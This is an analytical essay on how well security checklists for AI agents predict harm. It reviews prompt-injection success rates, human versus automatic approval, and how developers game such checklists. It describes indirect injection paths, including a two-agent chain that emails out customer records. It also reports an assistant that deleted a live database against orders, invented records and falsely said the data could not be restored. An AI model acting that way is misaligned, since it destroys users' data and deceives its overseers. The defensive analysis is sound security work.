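Every agent in the competition read untrusted text, so the results can't show how much safer an agent is without it. That comparison is hardly necessary for indirect injection, because outsiders have nowhere to plant an instruction if the agent reads nothing from them. It is more useful to know how dangerous untrusted text is to agents that do read it, and an earlier competition shows that this depends on how the text arrives.

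*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in one month. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which an attack succeeded.

| What the attacker achieved | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
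| All categories | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Participants chose how to attack, and the scenarios differed, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. But indirect attacks also succeeded more often in OpenAI's later tests. The model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

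This is a problem for a yes-or-no question. A help-desk bot that chats with strangers and an assistant that opens strangers' documents both process untrustworthy input, so both get a "yes" under the Rule of Two. If these results carry over to real use, the assistant that opens documents is considerably easier to hijack.

### The choice of model

In the 2026 competition, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. It varied much less by kind of agent, from 2.5 percent for coding agents to 3.1 percent for agents operating a computer and 4.8 percent for agents using tools. Participants didn't spread their efforts evenly, but Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often the attacks succeeded.

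Other tests also show large differences between models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which studies injections into documents that language models use to write compliance paperwork, reports average injection success rates from 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7 percent for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. None of the five rules applied to Email-Bot directly addresses how well the agent's model resists injection, so two assistants with identical checklist answers could face very different risks.

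A model's capability is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to injection, whether more capable models are assumed to be safer or, as in the Future of Life Institute's tiers, more dangerous. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which with only 13 models could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on the test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Zou and colleagues likewise found little connection between robustness and a model's size, its capability, or the computing power it used while answering.

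A model's newness doesn't reliably predict how well it resists attacks either. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5, 12.6 percent against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4 percent against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. A team has to look up how its particular model performed. These success rates don't measure how much damage a hijacked agent does, which could still depend on its capability.

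Resistance to injection has improved a great deal since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0 percent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios tried ten times each. With automatic review on, none of the 720 attempts worked against three recent Claude models. Without it, the average success rate was 0.09 percent, compared with 19.03 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

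Untrusted text may still be a danger sign for a team with such a model. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 4 percent, even if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and they may not. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email assistant that fell for fewer than 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks. When the attacks were adapted to the assistant's situation, 96.7 percent succeeded. After a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed, Willison (2026) was impressed but still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

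For now, it seems sensible to keep the question about untrusted text and add one about the model. A good track record can justify a lighter review, but it doesn't rule out an attack the way removing a necessary step would.

### Private data and the power to act

There is less evidence for the other two main properties. None of these competitions compared attacks on the same agent with and without access to private data. The argument for including private data is mostly logical, since an agent can't leak data it can't read.

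The table above gives some support to the idea that the power to act predicts harm, since indirect attacks produced prohibited actions even more often than breaches of confidentiality. The mail assistant that hid a contract deadline harmed its user even though nothing left the mailbox. These results favour a list like Meta's, which covers more than theft.

A team can't tell from the success rates how to weight the two properties, because the rates don't measure severity. A 36.8 percent success rate at triggering a minor prohibited action may lead to less harm than a 29.8 percent success rate at obtaining medical records.

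### Human approval

Three of the rules treat a person's approval as a reason for a lower score or a pass. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. An agent that rarely asks for approval and one that asks all day would get the same credit on a checklist.

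People's responses also depend on the kind of request. In ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people approved 97 percent of requests for individual actions but rejected 39 percent of its plans. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more carefully. It doesn't prove that they notice more dangers, since they may just dislike a plan's approach.

Anthropic also has some of the rare data on harm in real sessions. In May and June 2026, it used a model to grade harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions where people had approved the actions, and in 2.4 percent of those with automatic review.

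These figures compare human approval with another safeguard, while the usual comparison in a checklist is with no safeguard. They therefore don't show that human approval makes agents more dangerous. Users also chose their own settings, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, that alone could explain the difference. Flagged sessions are a small and unusual sample, and Anthropic published the analysis in support of its automatic review.

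The controlled experiment is more convincing because both reviewers judged the same commands. Automatic review blocked 89 percent of them. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking a person to click to approve, but points out that it would still let 11 percent through. For coding agents, at least, a list that gives credit for human approval and none for an automated check favors the less effective safeguard.

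### How common are the properties?

To estimate its yearly risk from a success rate in a test, a team also needs to know how many agents have the property and how often anyone attacks them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides part of the first number. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) and had Claude classify them.

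About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, but that group includes sending emails to customers, which is Email-Bot's main task.

These are percentages of calls, not of agents. Suppose every agent makes 200 calls. If irreversible calls are spread randomly among them, about 80 percent of agents will make at least one. If a few agents make nearly all of the irreversible calls, the share could be below 1 percent. Anthropic couldn't link calls from the same customer's agent, so its data don't show which case is closer to the truth. Agents that make many calls, such as coding agents, are also overrepresented in the data.

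In the data, a person was involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. So if a study found that unsupervised agents did more harm than supervised ones, the reason might be that their tasks were harder.

Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data, and they believe many of the riskiest calls were tests or simulations. Most importantly, they estimated how risky a call looked but didn't record whether it hurt anyone, so the study gives rough base rates for some cues but not for harm.

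### Why advisory counts mislead

OWASP's 2026 review of agent security draws on real failures, while its 2025 edition mostly listed plausible threats. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises it. Among the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, the ones with the most security advisories (public notices of a flaw) were:

| Project | Advisories |
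|---|---|
| n8n, a platform for automating workflows | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

The properties that these five have in common may not belong on a checklist, because an advisory only records that someone found a flaw and published it. Popular projects attract more researchers, and a company that pays for reports of flaws will receive more of them. A careful project that announces every flaw will look worse than one that fixes them quietly.

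Suppose two tools each contain 100 flaws. Researchers examine the popular one thoroughly and find 30, but spend little time on the obscure one and find 3. The count makes the first tool look ten times as dangerous, although the two are equally flawed.

Adoption can also create a false link between a property and danger. Agents with broad access can do more, so they become popular, researchers examine them more closely, and more advisories are published about them. A study could therefore find that broad access predicts advisories even if it had no effect on the number of flaws. Dividing the number of advisories by the number of users would help a little. It would be better to divide by the hours researchers spent looking for flaws, but nobody records those.

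The figures only weakly support Help Net Security's view that coding agents dominate these counts. Coding agents make up 28 of the 53 projects, but the two clear examples in the top five, Claude Code and Roo-Code, account for 33 of the top five's 118 advisories. A full list might look different.

The headline's claim has a similar weakness. OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents. That shows how widely the technique applies, but it doesn't mean that prompt injection is involved in 60 percent of incidents.

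Incident records are better evidence that a kind of harm can happen than of how often it happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that a checklist has a gap.

### What OWASP's contributors believe

AIVSS had no outcome data for its ten factors, so in December 2025 contributors to the project ranked ten categories of risk by severity. OWASP published the ranking as an appendix to version 0.8. Contributors put access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of agents' goals. Untraceable agents and failures that spread from one system to another came last.

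Dawes's work suggests using such a survey to choose what a checklist asks about, since experts are often better at choosing cues than at combining them. The ranking is a reason to ask about permissions and critical systems on any list. It can't support the numbers in the formula, because contributors ranked kinds of attack and failure and did not rate the ten factors that the formula adds up.

The people who answered the survey had helped with the project, although OWASP calls the survey an external validation signal. The appendix doesn't say how many people answered. The survey's order also differs from the order in the rest of the document, where OWASP says it lists the same ten risks from most to least severe, as assessed by experts. That list puts manipulation of an agent's goals last and spreading failures third, but the survey puts manipulation near the top and spreading failures near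 the bottom.

The average ratings were close together, differing by at most 31 percent of the available range. OWASP takes this as support for a weighted score with many factors, but it might equally mean that contributors disagreed. If half rate a risk 1 and half rate it 10, its average is 5.5, the same as for a risk that everyone considers moderate. Even if contributors did agree, similar ratings would favour equal weights, which the formula already uses.

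### Simple and learned rules on the same agents

Researchers have compared simple rules with learned ones for judging each action an agent takes as it works, whereas a checklist sorts agents before deployment.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) presents two versions of one defence. The first uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The second uses eleven yes-or-no tests, which a computer search combined into rules based on past runs. Both send doubtful actions to a language model to judge. In the table, sensitivity is the share of attacks blocked, and specificity is the share of harmless runs left alone.

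| Test | XGBoost: sensitivity, specificity | Rules: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Many past runs (5,380) | 96.8%, 96.4% | 95.3%, 89.3% |
| The same past runs, but unfamiliar tasks | 90.9%, 64.4% | 95.0%, 79.1% |
| Few past runs (670) | 91.2%, 69.1% | 93.2%, 87.1% |

These results match the research on houses, cities and graduate students. The learned model, XGBoost, was better when it had plenty of data and the tasks were familiar, but the rules were better on both measures when data was scarce or the tasks were new. This was true even in the last test, where XGBoost had some extra runs to learn from. The problem was clearest with the shopping agent, which had only 11 harmless runs. XGBoost let 4 of them proceed, and the rules let 8 proceed.

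In the first test, however, the rules sent 31 percent of decisions to the judge, compared with 3.1 percent for XGBoost. The rules' results therefore also depend on a second language model. Sequeira and Iqbal recommend the learned version for most companies because they expect them to have enough data. That may be right for judging actions, since a busy agent produces thousands of records a week, but a company that wants to predict which of its agents will leak data has far fewer cases.

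*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gives each task a risk budget. The system cut the success rate of attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 percent on the hardest of four benchmarks, and to 1.4 percent or less on the other three. The agents completed about as much of their normal work as they did without it.

Du and colleagues compared separate limits for each category of task with a single set of limits for a whole field of work. In telecommunications, attacks succeeded 6.4 percent of the time with the detailed limits and 7.5 percent with the general ones. On another benchmark, the figures were 1.4 and 2.1 percent. Much of the detail made little difference, as with Dawes's weights.

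Neither study tested whether access to private data or any other property on the usual lists predicts harm. They show that simple rules with good cues can be competitive when applied to agents.

### Harm without an attacker

In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database with no attacker involved, even though its user had told it to change nothing. According to Help Net Security's account of the OWASP review, the assistant also invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data.

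If the assistant read only its user's instructions, it had access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it, which are two of Meta's three properties. It would have passed both the Rule of Two and the lethal trifecta test. Under the illustrative tree in the previous section, it would have gone to review at the first question, because it could change a live system and the user's instruction was evidently not a reliable check.

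OWASP points out that the permissions that let the assistant destroy the database by mistake are the same ones an attacker would exploit through an injection, so restricting them protects against both. Willison treats accidental damage and injection as separate problems and worries more about injection. The Replit case doesn't show which is more common, but it does show that serious harm can happen without untrusted text.

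Du and colleagues provide some similar experimental evidence from giving agents harmless error messages, such as a notice that a web page didn't exist. Without a defence, agents responded unsafely in 83.3 percent of runs, for example by searching parts of a website that the user hadn't asked them to open. The rate was 11.1 percent for a different error, about the number of requests. Both figures probably come from few runs, but they suggest that ordinary obstacles can lead an agent to exceed its authority.

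### Harm spread over several steps or agents

A checklist examines one agent at one moment, so it can miss harm that comes from repeated actions. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service. One restart is harmless, but an attacker who makes the agent restart the service repeatedly can keep it offline, even though the agent has permission for every restart. The answer to "Can the agent restart services?" is "yes" in both cases.

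Harm can also build up across sessions. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents that rarely fall for an injection during one interaction may still act on it in a later one. This weakens Meta's idea of applying its limit to each session separately, unless nothing carries over between sessions.

Two agents can also complete a chain that neither completes alone. Suppose one agent reads public comments and writes summaries to a shared file, and a second agent reads that file, has access to customer records, and sends email. The first has no access to private data. The second seems to read only internal text, so an assessor might record no untrusted input. Each agent passes the Rule of Two, yet an instruction in a public comment could reach the second agent through the summary and make it email out the records. The assessor should have asked where the text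 in the file came from.

### Compromised software packages

The usual lists cover what an agent can do but largely leave out who wrote its parts. In March 2026, attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent systems to language models. These versions were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. One bad component can therefore spread widely, though a download isn't necessarily a break-in, since automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly.

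Another package, postmark-mcp, was harmless for fifteen versions before its publisher added one line that sent data to an outsider. A team that had assessed its agent before that update would have given the same answers after it, because the change was in a component the team already trusted, and the agent had gained no new tool and read no new source of text.

AIVSS names the supply chain as one of its ten categories of risk, but none of the ten factors in its formula records where a component came from. A checklist could add a question about this, such as whether anyone reviews updates before installing them. Users would also have to go through the checklist again after each update.

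### Cues that lose their validity

Even a cue that once predicted harm well can stop doing so. Human approval may become a less valid cue within an afternoon as the reviewer gets tired. Results on injection change over months, as developers train new models and attackers look for new weaknesses. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its injection competition five times between the first quarter and August of 2026. Each round is meant to have new scenarios and current models, which keeps the test relevant but makes it hard to compare rates between rounds.

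Two state laws rely on a cue that could also become less reliable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models count as frontier models, the most advanced kind. This is in effect a checklist with one question. Legislators care about dangerous capabilities, which are hard to measure. They chose computation as a proxy because more of it had generally produced more capable models.

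Better training methods weaken that connection. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 3 × 10^26 operations to reach would take 10^26 a year later and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. By then, an equally dangerous model would fall below the threshold.

Computation would still be relevant, since a model far above the threshold would probably still be capable. The threshold would lose sensitivity and miss a larger share of capable models, but its specificity might not get worse. The Future of Life Institute's fixed limit of 10^27 operations would lose sensitivity in the same way, but later.

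Lowering the threshold for training operations would help for a while, but it would also cover more harmless models. A property remains a useful warning sign for longer if it is part of how harm happens than if it has only accompanied harm in the past. Permission to delete a database will be dangerous for as long as the database matters, whichever model has it, whereas the number of training operations indicates danger only while training methods stay roughly the same.

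## How do developers and attackers game a checklist?

Gaming a checklist means changing the answers without reducing the risk they represent. A computing threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve, even if nobody games it, but people also try to get around rules that burden them. The agent's developer is the most likely to do this, because a pass avoids a review and lets the product ship. An outside attacker has no use for a pass and instead looks for agents that passed but are still vulnerable.

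*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) notes that some early research on manipulation assumed a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper describes this as a poor fit when both sides can gain, as when a good student gets into a good college. A security team and a developer can also both gain, since neither wants customers' data to leak, but a security team and a thief can't.

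Attackers can make a checklist less accurate without changing any of its answers. At the invented company from the first section, the checklist flagged 16 of the 20 agents that leaked data. Suppose attackers learn that flagged agents get closer attention and target the agents that passed, so that 12 of those leak data instead of 4. Even if 16 flagged agents still leak, sensitivity falls from 80 to 57 percent. A published rule also shows attackers which controls let an agent pass. If mail assistants pass because they read only mail from trusted senders, those senders' accounts become more valuable to steal.

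### When a change is worth making

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a two-player game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change his features, at a cost. Jury wants to classify him by his original features. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains him 2. He therefore makes the least costly change that gets him accepted if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

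One example is the number of books in a family's home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used it to select students, parents could fill an attic with unread books, which cost little compared with the value of a place at the school. The school would then learn very little from the number.

In an invented example, a full review would take an agent's developer 40 hours. The developer could avoid it by rewording one answer, which takes an hour, or by disconnecting the customer database, which would take 60 hours because several features depend on it. A developer who cares only about time will reword the answer. If rewording were impossible, the same developer would accept the review, since disconnecting the database would take longer.

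A good cue is hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested a classifier designed to anticipate gaming on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a malicious link to look harmless also defeats the purpose of the message. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged how hard the cues were to change. The question "Does the agent's account have permission to read the customer database?" is also hard to fake, because a developer who gives up the permission loses the use of the database. "Is the data sensitive?" is easier to fake, because a developer can answer "no" without changing what the agent can access.

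A team can also compensate for gaming by making the rule stricter. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that for a weighted sum with a cutoff, the best response is to raise the cutoff by the largest amount that anyone would find it worthwhile to add to their score. Suppose a tally passes agents with at most one of three properties, and every developer can easily hide one. Agents with two properties then pass too. If the team allows none, an agent with two still shows one and fails, while an agent with one can hide it and pass. This restores the original results, but an agent whose developer honestly reports one property now fails.

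The standard model also assumes that people know the rule perfectly and respond rationally. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) questions this, citing evidence that people sometimes put effort into changes that move them in the wrong direction. The assumption is fairly realistic for a published list of three questions but less so for a formula with ten factors.

Developers also differ in how tempted they are to game a checklist. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, and real improvement, which is reliable but takes more effort. In this model, people close to the cutoff prefer manipulation. If developers behave this way, the agents that only just pass deserve the closest look.

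### Changing the answer or changing the agent

Hardt's model treats every change as manipulation, but a developer who disconnects the database to pass the checklist has done exactly what the security team wanted. The distinction between gaming and real improvement comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* They ask when an evaluator who sees only the results can reward improvement without also rewarding gaming.

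In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework score only. If only the test counts, cheating earns more per hour than studying. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points, and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3.

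Whether grades can motivate a student to study depends on how long it takes to match an hour of studying by cheating and copying. Here it would take 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total, so studying is faster. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, matching the hour of studying would take only 48 minutes in total. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores could then persuade a student interested only in grades to study.

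Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such scheme for combining answers can produce the effort the evaluator wants, a simple weighted sum can too. A more complicated scheme therefore doesn't help, but measuring something else might. A security team could supplement the developer's form with a test that tries to reach secret files through the agent's account. Removing the agent's access to those files would improve both results, while rewording the form would improve only the form's result.

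The theorem requires the evaluator to know roughly how much each kind of effort changes each score. It also applies to scores that keep rewarding improvement, but a checklist has a cutoff, so a developer who has already passed gets no credit for making the agent safer. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) assumes that under a pass-or-fail rule, people do just enough to be fairly sure of passing.

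Real and cosmetic changes can produce the same answer on a form.

| Change | Answer it produces | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's access to secret files | No private data | Lower |
| Reclassify the same files as "not sensitive" | No private data | None |
| Block mail from everyone except a few known senders | No untrusted input | Lower, if those senders' accounts are secure |
| Label the existing inbox "trusted" | No untrusted input | None |
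| Split the task between two agents | Each agent passes | None, if text and data still flow between them |

A control can also stop working over time while remaining on the checklist. Meta describes a hypothetical coding agent that satisfies the Rule of Two by filtering everything it reads by author. When the filter blocks something harmless, a person can mark it as a false positive and let the agent read it. This works if reviewers look at each item, but if they clear a backlog of hundreds at once, the agent is reading untrusted text again while the form still lists its input as filtered.

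Some checklist questions lead to changes that nobody wanted. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on a child welfare tool that includes a family's use of public services, such as food stamps, in its risk score. Families may go without help they need so they don't look dangerous. A checklist that counted an agent's past security findings against it would give the developer a reason to stop looking for flaws.

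### One approval step, several scores

An assessor can change a result considerably without giving a plainly false answer. Email-Bot, with a CVSS of 6.0, scored 7.7 on the AIVSS formula when it sent mail freely. Suppose its company sends every agent rated High to a full review, so the developer needs a score of 6.9 or less to avoid one.

| What the assessor records | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
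| No approval step | 6.0 + 1.746 | 7.7, High |
| Approval, as lower autonomy | 6.0 + 1.358 | 7.4, High |
| Approval, as partial mitigation | 7.746 × 0.83 | 6.4, Medium |
| Approval, as both | 7.358 × 0.83 | 6.1, Medium |
| No approval step, but the flaw is only theoretical | 6.0 + 0.9 | 6.9, Medium |

The three rows with approval describe the same assistant with the same button. Whether the assistant goes to review depends on where the assessor records the button on the form.

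OWASP tells assessors to assume there is no mitigation unless they can demonstrate controls that are effective and validated. But its definition of partial mitigation covers controls that are incomplete, hard to enforce or untested, so an assessor could claim partial mitigation with very little proof. For Email-Bot, the claim takes 1.3 points off the score, more than removing three of the ten risk factors entirely. Partial mitigation also makes a Critical rating impossible, because it limits the score to 83 percent of the maximum of 10, or 8.3, which is below the Critical band. OWASP's ten worked examples all assume no mitigation. Claiming partial mitigation for each would move nine of them down a band.

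Recording the approval in both places gives credit for it twice, and OWASP's scoring steps do not rule this out. The last row of the table requires no change to the assistant. If the assessor departs from OWASP's default and decides that nobody has shown the attack to work, the uplift falls by almost half.

None of this requires dishonesty, because an assessor can sincerely regard approval as a mitigation and a team under pressure to ship can sincerely prefer that view. A company can prevent much of this by deciding in advance where approval belongs. OWASP also recommends that a committee from security, privacy and engineering classify each agent, so that developers don't grade their own work. The committee still depends on the developers for technical details.

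### Are simple rules easier to game?

A short rule seems easier to game than a longer checklist because a developer can see at once which answer to change and how far the agent is from a pass. The Rule of Two is very easy to game this way, since recording one approval step turns Email-Bot's fail into a pass.

Known cutoffs also lead to bunching, where cases pile up just on the passing side. If a company has 40 agents scoring 6.8 or 6.9 on AIVSS and only three scoring 7.0 or 7.1, the developers were probably aiming for the cutoff. The scores don't show whether they removed just enough access to pass or only reworded a few answers.

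Developers can also exploit broad categories. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the international banking rules of 1988, which sorted assets into a few risk groups and required the same capital for everything in a group. Critics soon pointed out that a bank could earn more by choosing the riskier assets within a group, without having to hold more capital. Checklists for agents have the same problem. Once an agent counts as having access to private data, its developer gains nothing on the checklist by limiting how much of that data the agent can see.

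Regulators responded with a more detailed system, which banks also learned to exploit. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate let the bank hold less capital. Regulators had to approve the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. Two banks might therefore lend to the same firm in the same year, with the estimate of the firm's default risk affecting the capital requirement at only one of them. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital. Losses on those loans were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the loans were. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates,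 the capital required for the loans under the new system would have been 76 percent higher.

The estimates were least accurate where banks had the most to gain, for example at banks that were short of capital. The gap between capital requirements and actual losses was also larger where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves. Behn and colleagues, who don't accuse anyone of fraud, found that loans issued after the reform had more optimistic estimates than loans issued just before it. They found no significant change in the estimates for existing loans when a bank moved them to the new system.

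This is strong evidence that people can game a complicated rule, and Behn and colleagues think it supports simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. It doesn't show that simple rules are harder to game in general. Under the older system, the capital required for most company loans was a fixed percentage, so banks had no estimate to adjust. The new system gave banks discretion that regulators could not easily check, and a short checklist can have the same weakness. In the Rule of Two, what counts as "trustworthy" or "sensitive" is largely up to the person filling it in. A much longer list would leave less to that person's judgment if software read the answers directly from the agent's permissions.

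An outside benchmark may also help. The banks' bias was weaker for firms with a credit rating from an independent agency, perhaps because regulators could compare the bank's assessment with the agency's. Only 0.1 percent of the firms had such a rating, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that independent tests of even a few agents might make developers more careful.

### Secret and random criteria

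If developers game a rule because they know it, the security team could hide it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how law schools responded when the magazine U.S. News published the exact weights behind its law school ranking. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. The magazine later signalled that it would be less open about its methods.

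Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can work out a rule by watching the decisions it produces. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. A developer who has taken ten agents through a secret review will know roughly what questions to expect, while a new colleague will not.

Random criteria are harder to work out. In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. The employer wants both done. If the worker knows how much each task counts, they put too much effort into the easier one. But if a coin toss decides which task counts for more, and the worker learns the result only after doing the work, a worker who dislikes risk will spread their effort across both.

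The worker has to be paid for bearing this risk, so the method isn't always worthwhile. In the model, it can beat every transparent scheme when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task. It does worse if the worker hardly minds risk or the employer doesn't much need both tasks done. The last condition applies to data theft through agents. Closing one link is enough to stop the theft, so there is little reason to make developers work on all three. The argument for random criteria is stronger for accidents, where every dangerous permission needs attention.

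In either case, hiding the criteria has serious drawbacks. Meta designed its rule to help developers compare designs, but they can't design an agent to meet a rule they can't see, and outsiders can't criticise it.

A team can keep the questions public and choose at random which answers to verify. Suppose an undetected false answer saves a developer 40 hours, a detected one loses them 200, and an audit always finds the truth. On average, lying loses time once the team audits more than one agent in six. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) reports a related result by Braverman and Garg. When a rule uses a single measured feature, some randomness in the decision can make it more accurate, and under the best random rule people do better by not manipulating that feature. Random audits keep the decision itself predictable, which is fairer to honest developers, but they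 work only for answers that someone can check.

### Simple rules against an opponent who adapts

Audits don't deter outside attackers. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple rules fail against intelligent competitors: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." This is a serious objection to defending a security checklist with the research on houses, cities and heart patients, because they don't try to defeat the rule.

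In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) tested the objection with a computer tournament. Ten strategies played each other in randomly drawn games, which varied in the number of possible moves, how far the players' interests conflicted, and how many payoffs were unknown. The most sophisticated strategy played the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A much simpler one, Level-1, ignored the opponent's interests. It treated all the opponent's moves as equally likely and picked the action with the highest average payoff, which is another form of equal weighting.

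According to Hertwig and colleagues, Level-1 did better than the Nash strategy on all three measures, including each strategy's result against its worst possible opponent. The Nash strategy is the best reply only to an opponent who also plays it, and most of its opponents did not.

But these games were played only once, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds. A company reuses its checklist, and attackers can study it. In an invented example, a security team can test either its mail agents or its web agents each week, and testing prevents any attack on that group. An attack causes a loss of 10 if it hits untested mail agents and 8 if it hits untested web agents. Under the level-1 rule, the team always tests the mail agents, because an attack on them causes the larger loss. Alternatively, the team can choose at random each week, picking the mail agents with probability 5/9. The table gives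 the average weekly loss.

| | Attacker picks a target at random | Attacker knows the team's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Always test the mail agents | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Choose at random | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The simple rule is slightly better against an inattentive attacker but much worse against an attentive one. The tournament didn't test this kind of randomness, because its Nash strategy used only equilibria in which each player picks a definite action.

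Simple rules can also do well in repeated games if they respond to what the opponent does. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig mention tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It performed remarkably well in early tournaments, although later research has qualified that result. Unlike the players in those tournaments, a security team has nothing to gain from cooperating with an attacker, but it can still benefit from responding quickly. If an attacker gets in through an agent that passed the checklist because its inbox was "trusted", the team can stop accepting that answer for all its other agents the same day.

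## When does passing a checklist create false confidence?

A pass can mislead even if nobody has gamed the answers. False assurance means having more confidence in an agent after a pass than the remaining risk justifies. Some extra confidence is reasonable, because agents that pass a useful checklist are safer on average.

Suppose another invented company runs 1,000 agents, 50 of which would leak data within a year. Its checklist flags 40 of those 50 and 285 of the 950 harmless agents.

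| | Would leak data | Would not leak data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 285 | 325 |
| Passed | 10 | 665 | 675 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Before the check, an agent picked at random had a 5 percent chance of leaking data. If it passes, the chance falls to 10 in 675, or about 1.5 percent. That is a large improvement, but a department that deploys 50 of the passed agents still has about a 53 percent chance of at least one leak, if the leaks are independent.

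### When extra access cancels the benefit

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, a pattern called risk compensation. An owner whose agent has passed a checklist might connect it to more customer records, let it run overnight, or stop reading its logs. Giving a trusted agent more freedom can be sensible, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests that teams consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits work. But the extra freedom can add more risk than the safety measures removed.

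Exposure here means anything that makes a leak more harmful, such as the number of records an agent can reach. If harm grows in proportion to exposure, the break-even point is easy to calculate:

break-even multiple = chance of a leak before the check ÷ chance after a pass = 5 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 3.4

If owners give agents that pass the checklist more than about 3.4 times as much exposure, each one's expected harm is higher than before the check. Exposure can exceed that threshold quickly because increases multiply. An agent that can reach twice as many records, and whose leaks go unnoticed for twice as long, has four times the exposure.

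For the company as a whole, the limit also depends on how many of the flagged agents' leaks the full reviews prevent. If they prevent all 40, total harm exceeds its original level only when passed agents get more than five times the exposure. If they prevent half, the limit is three times.

The break-even point falls sharply if the checklist is worse than the company thinks. If it caught only 30 of the 50 dangerous agents, 20 would pass, and a passed agent would have a 2.9 percent chance of leaking data. Doubling that agent's access would then more than cancel the checklist's benefit.

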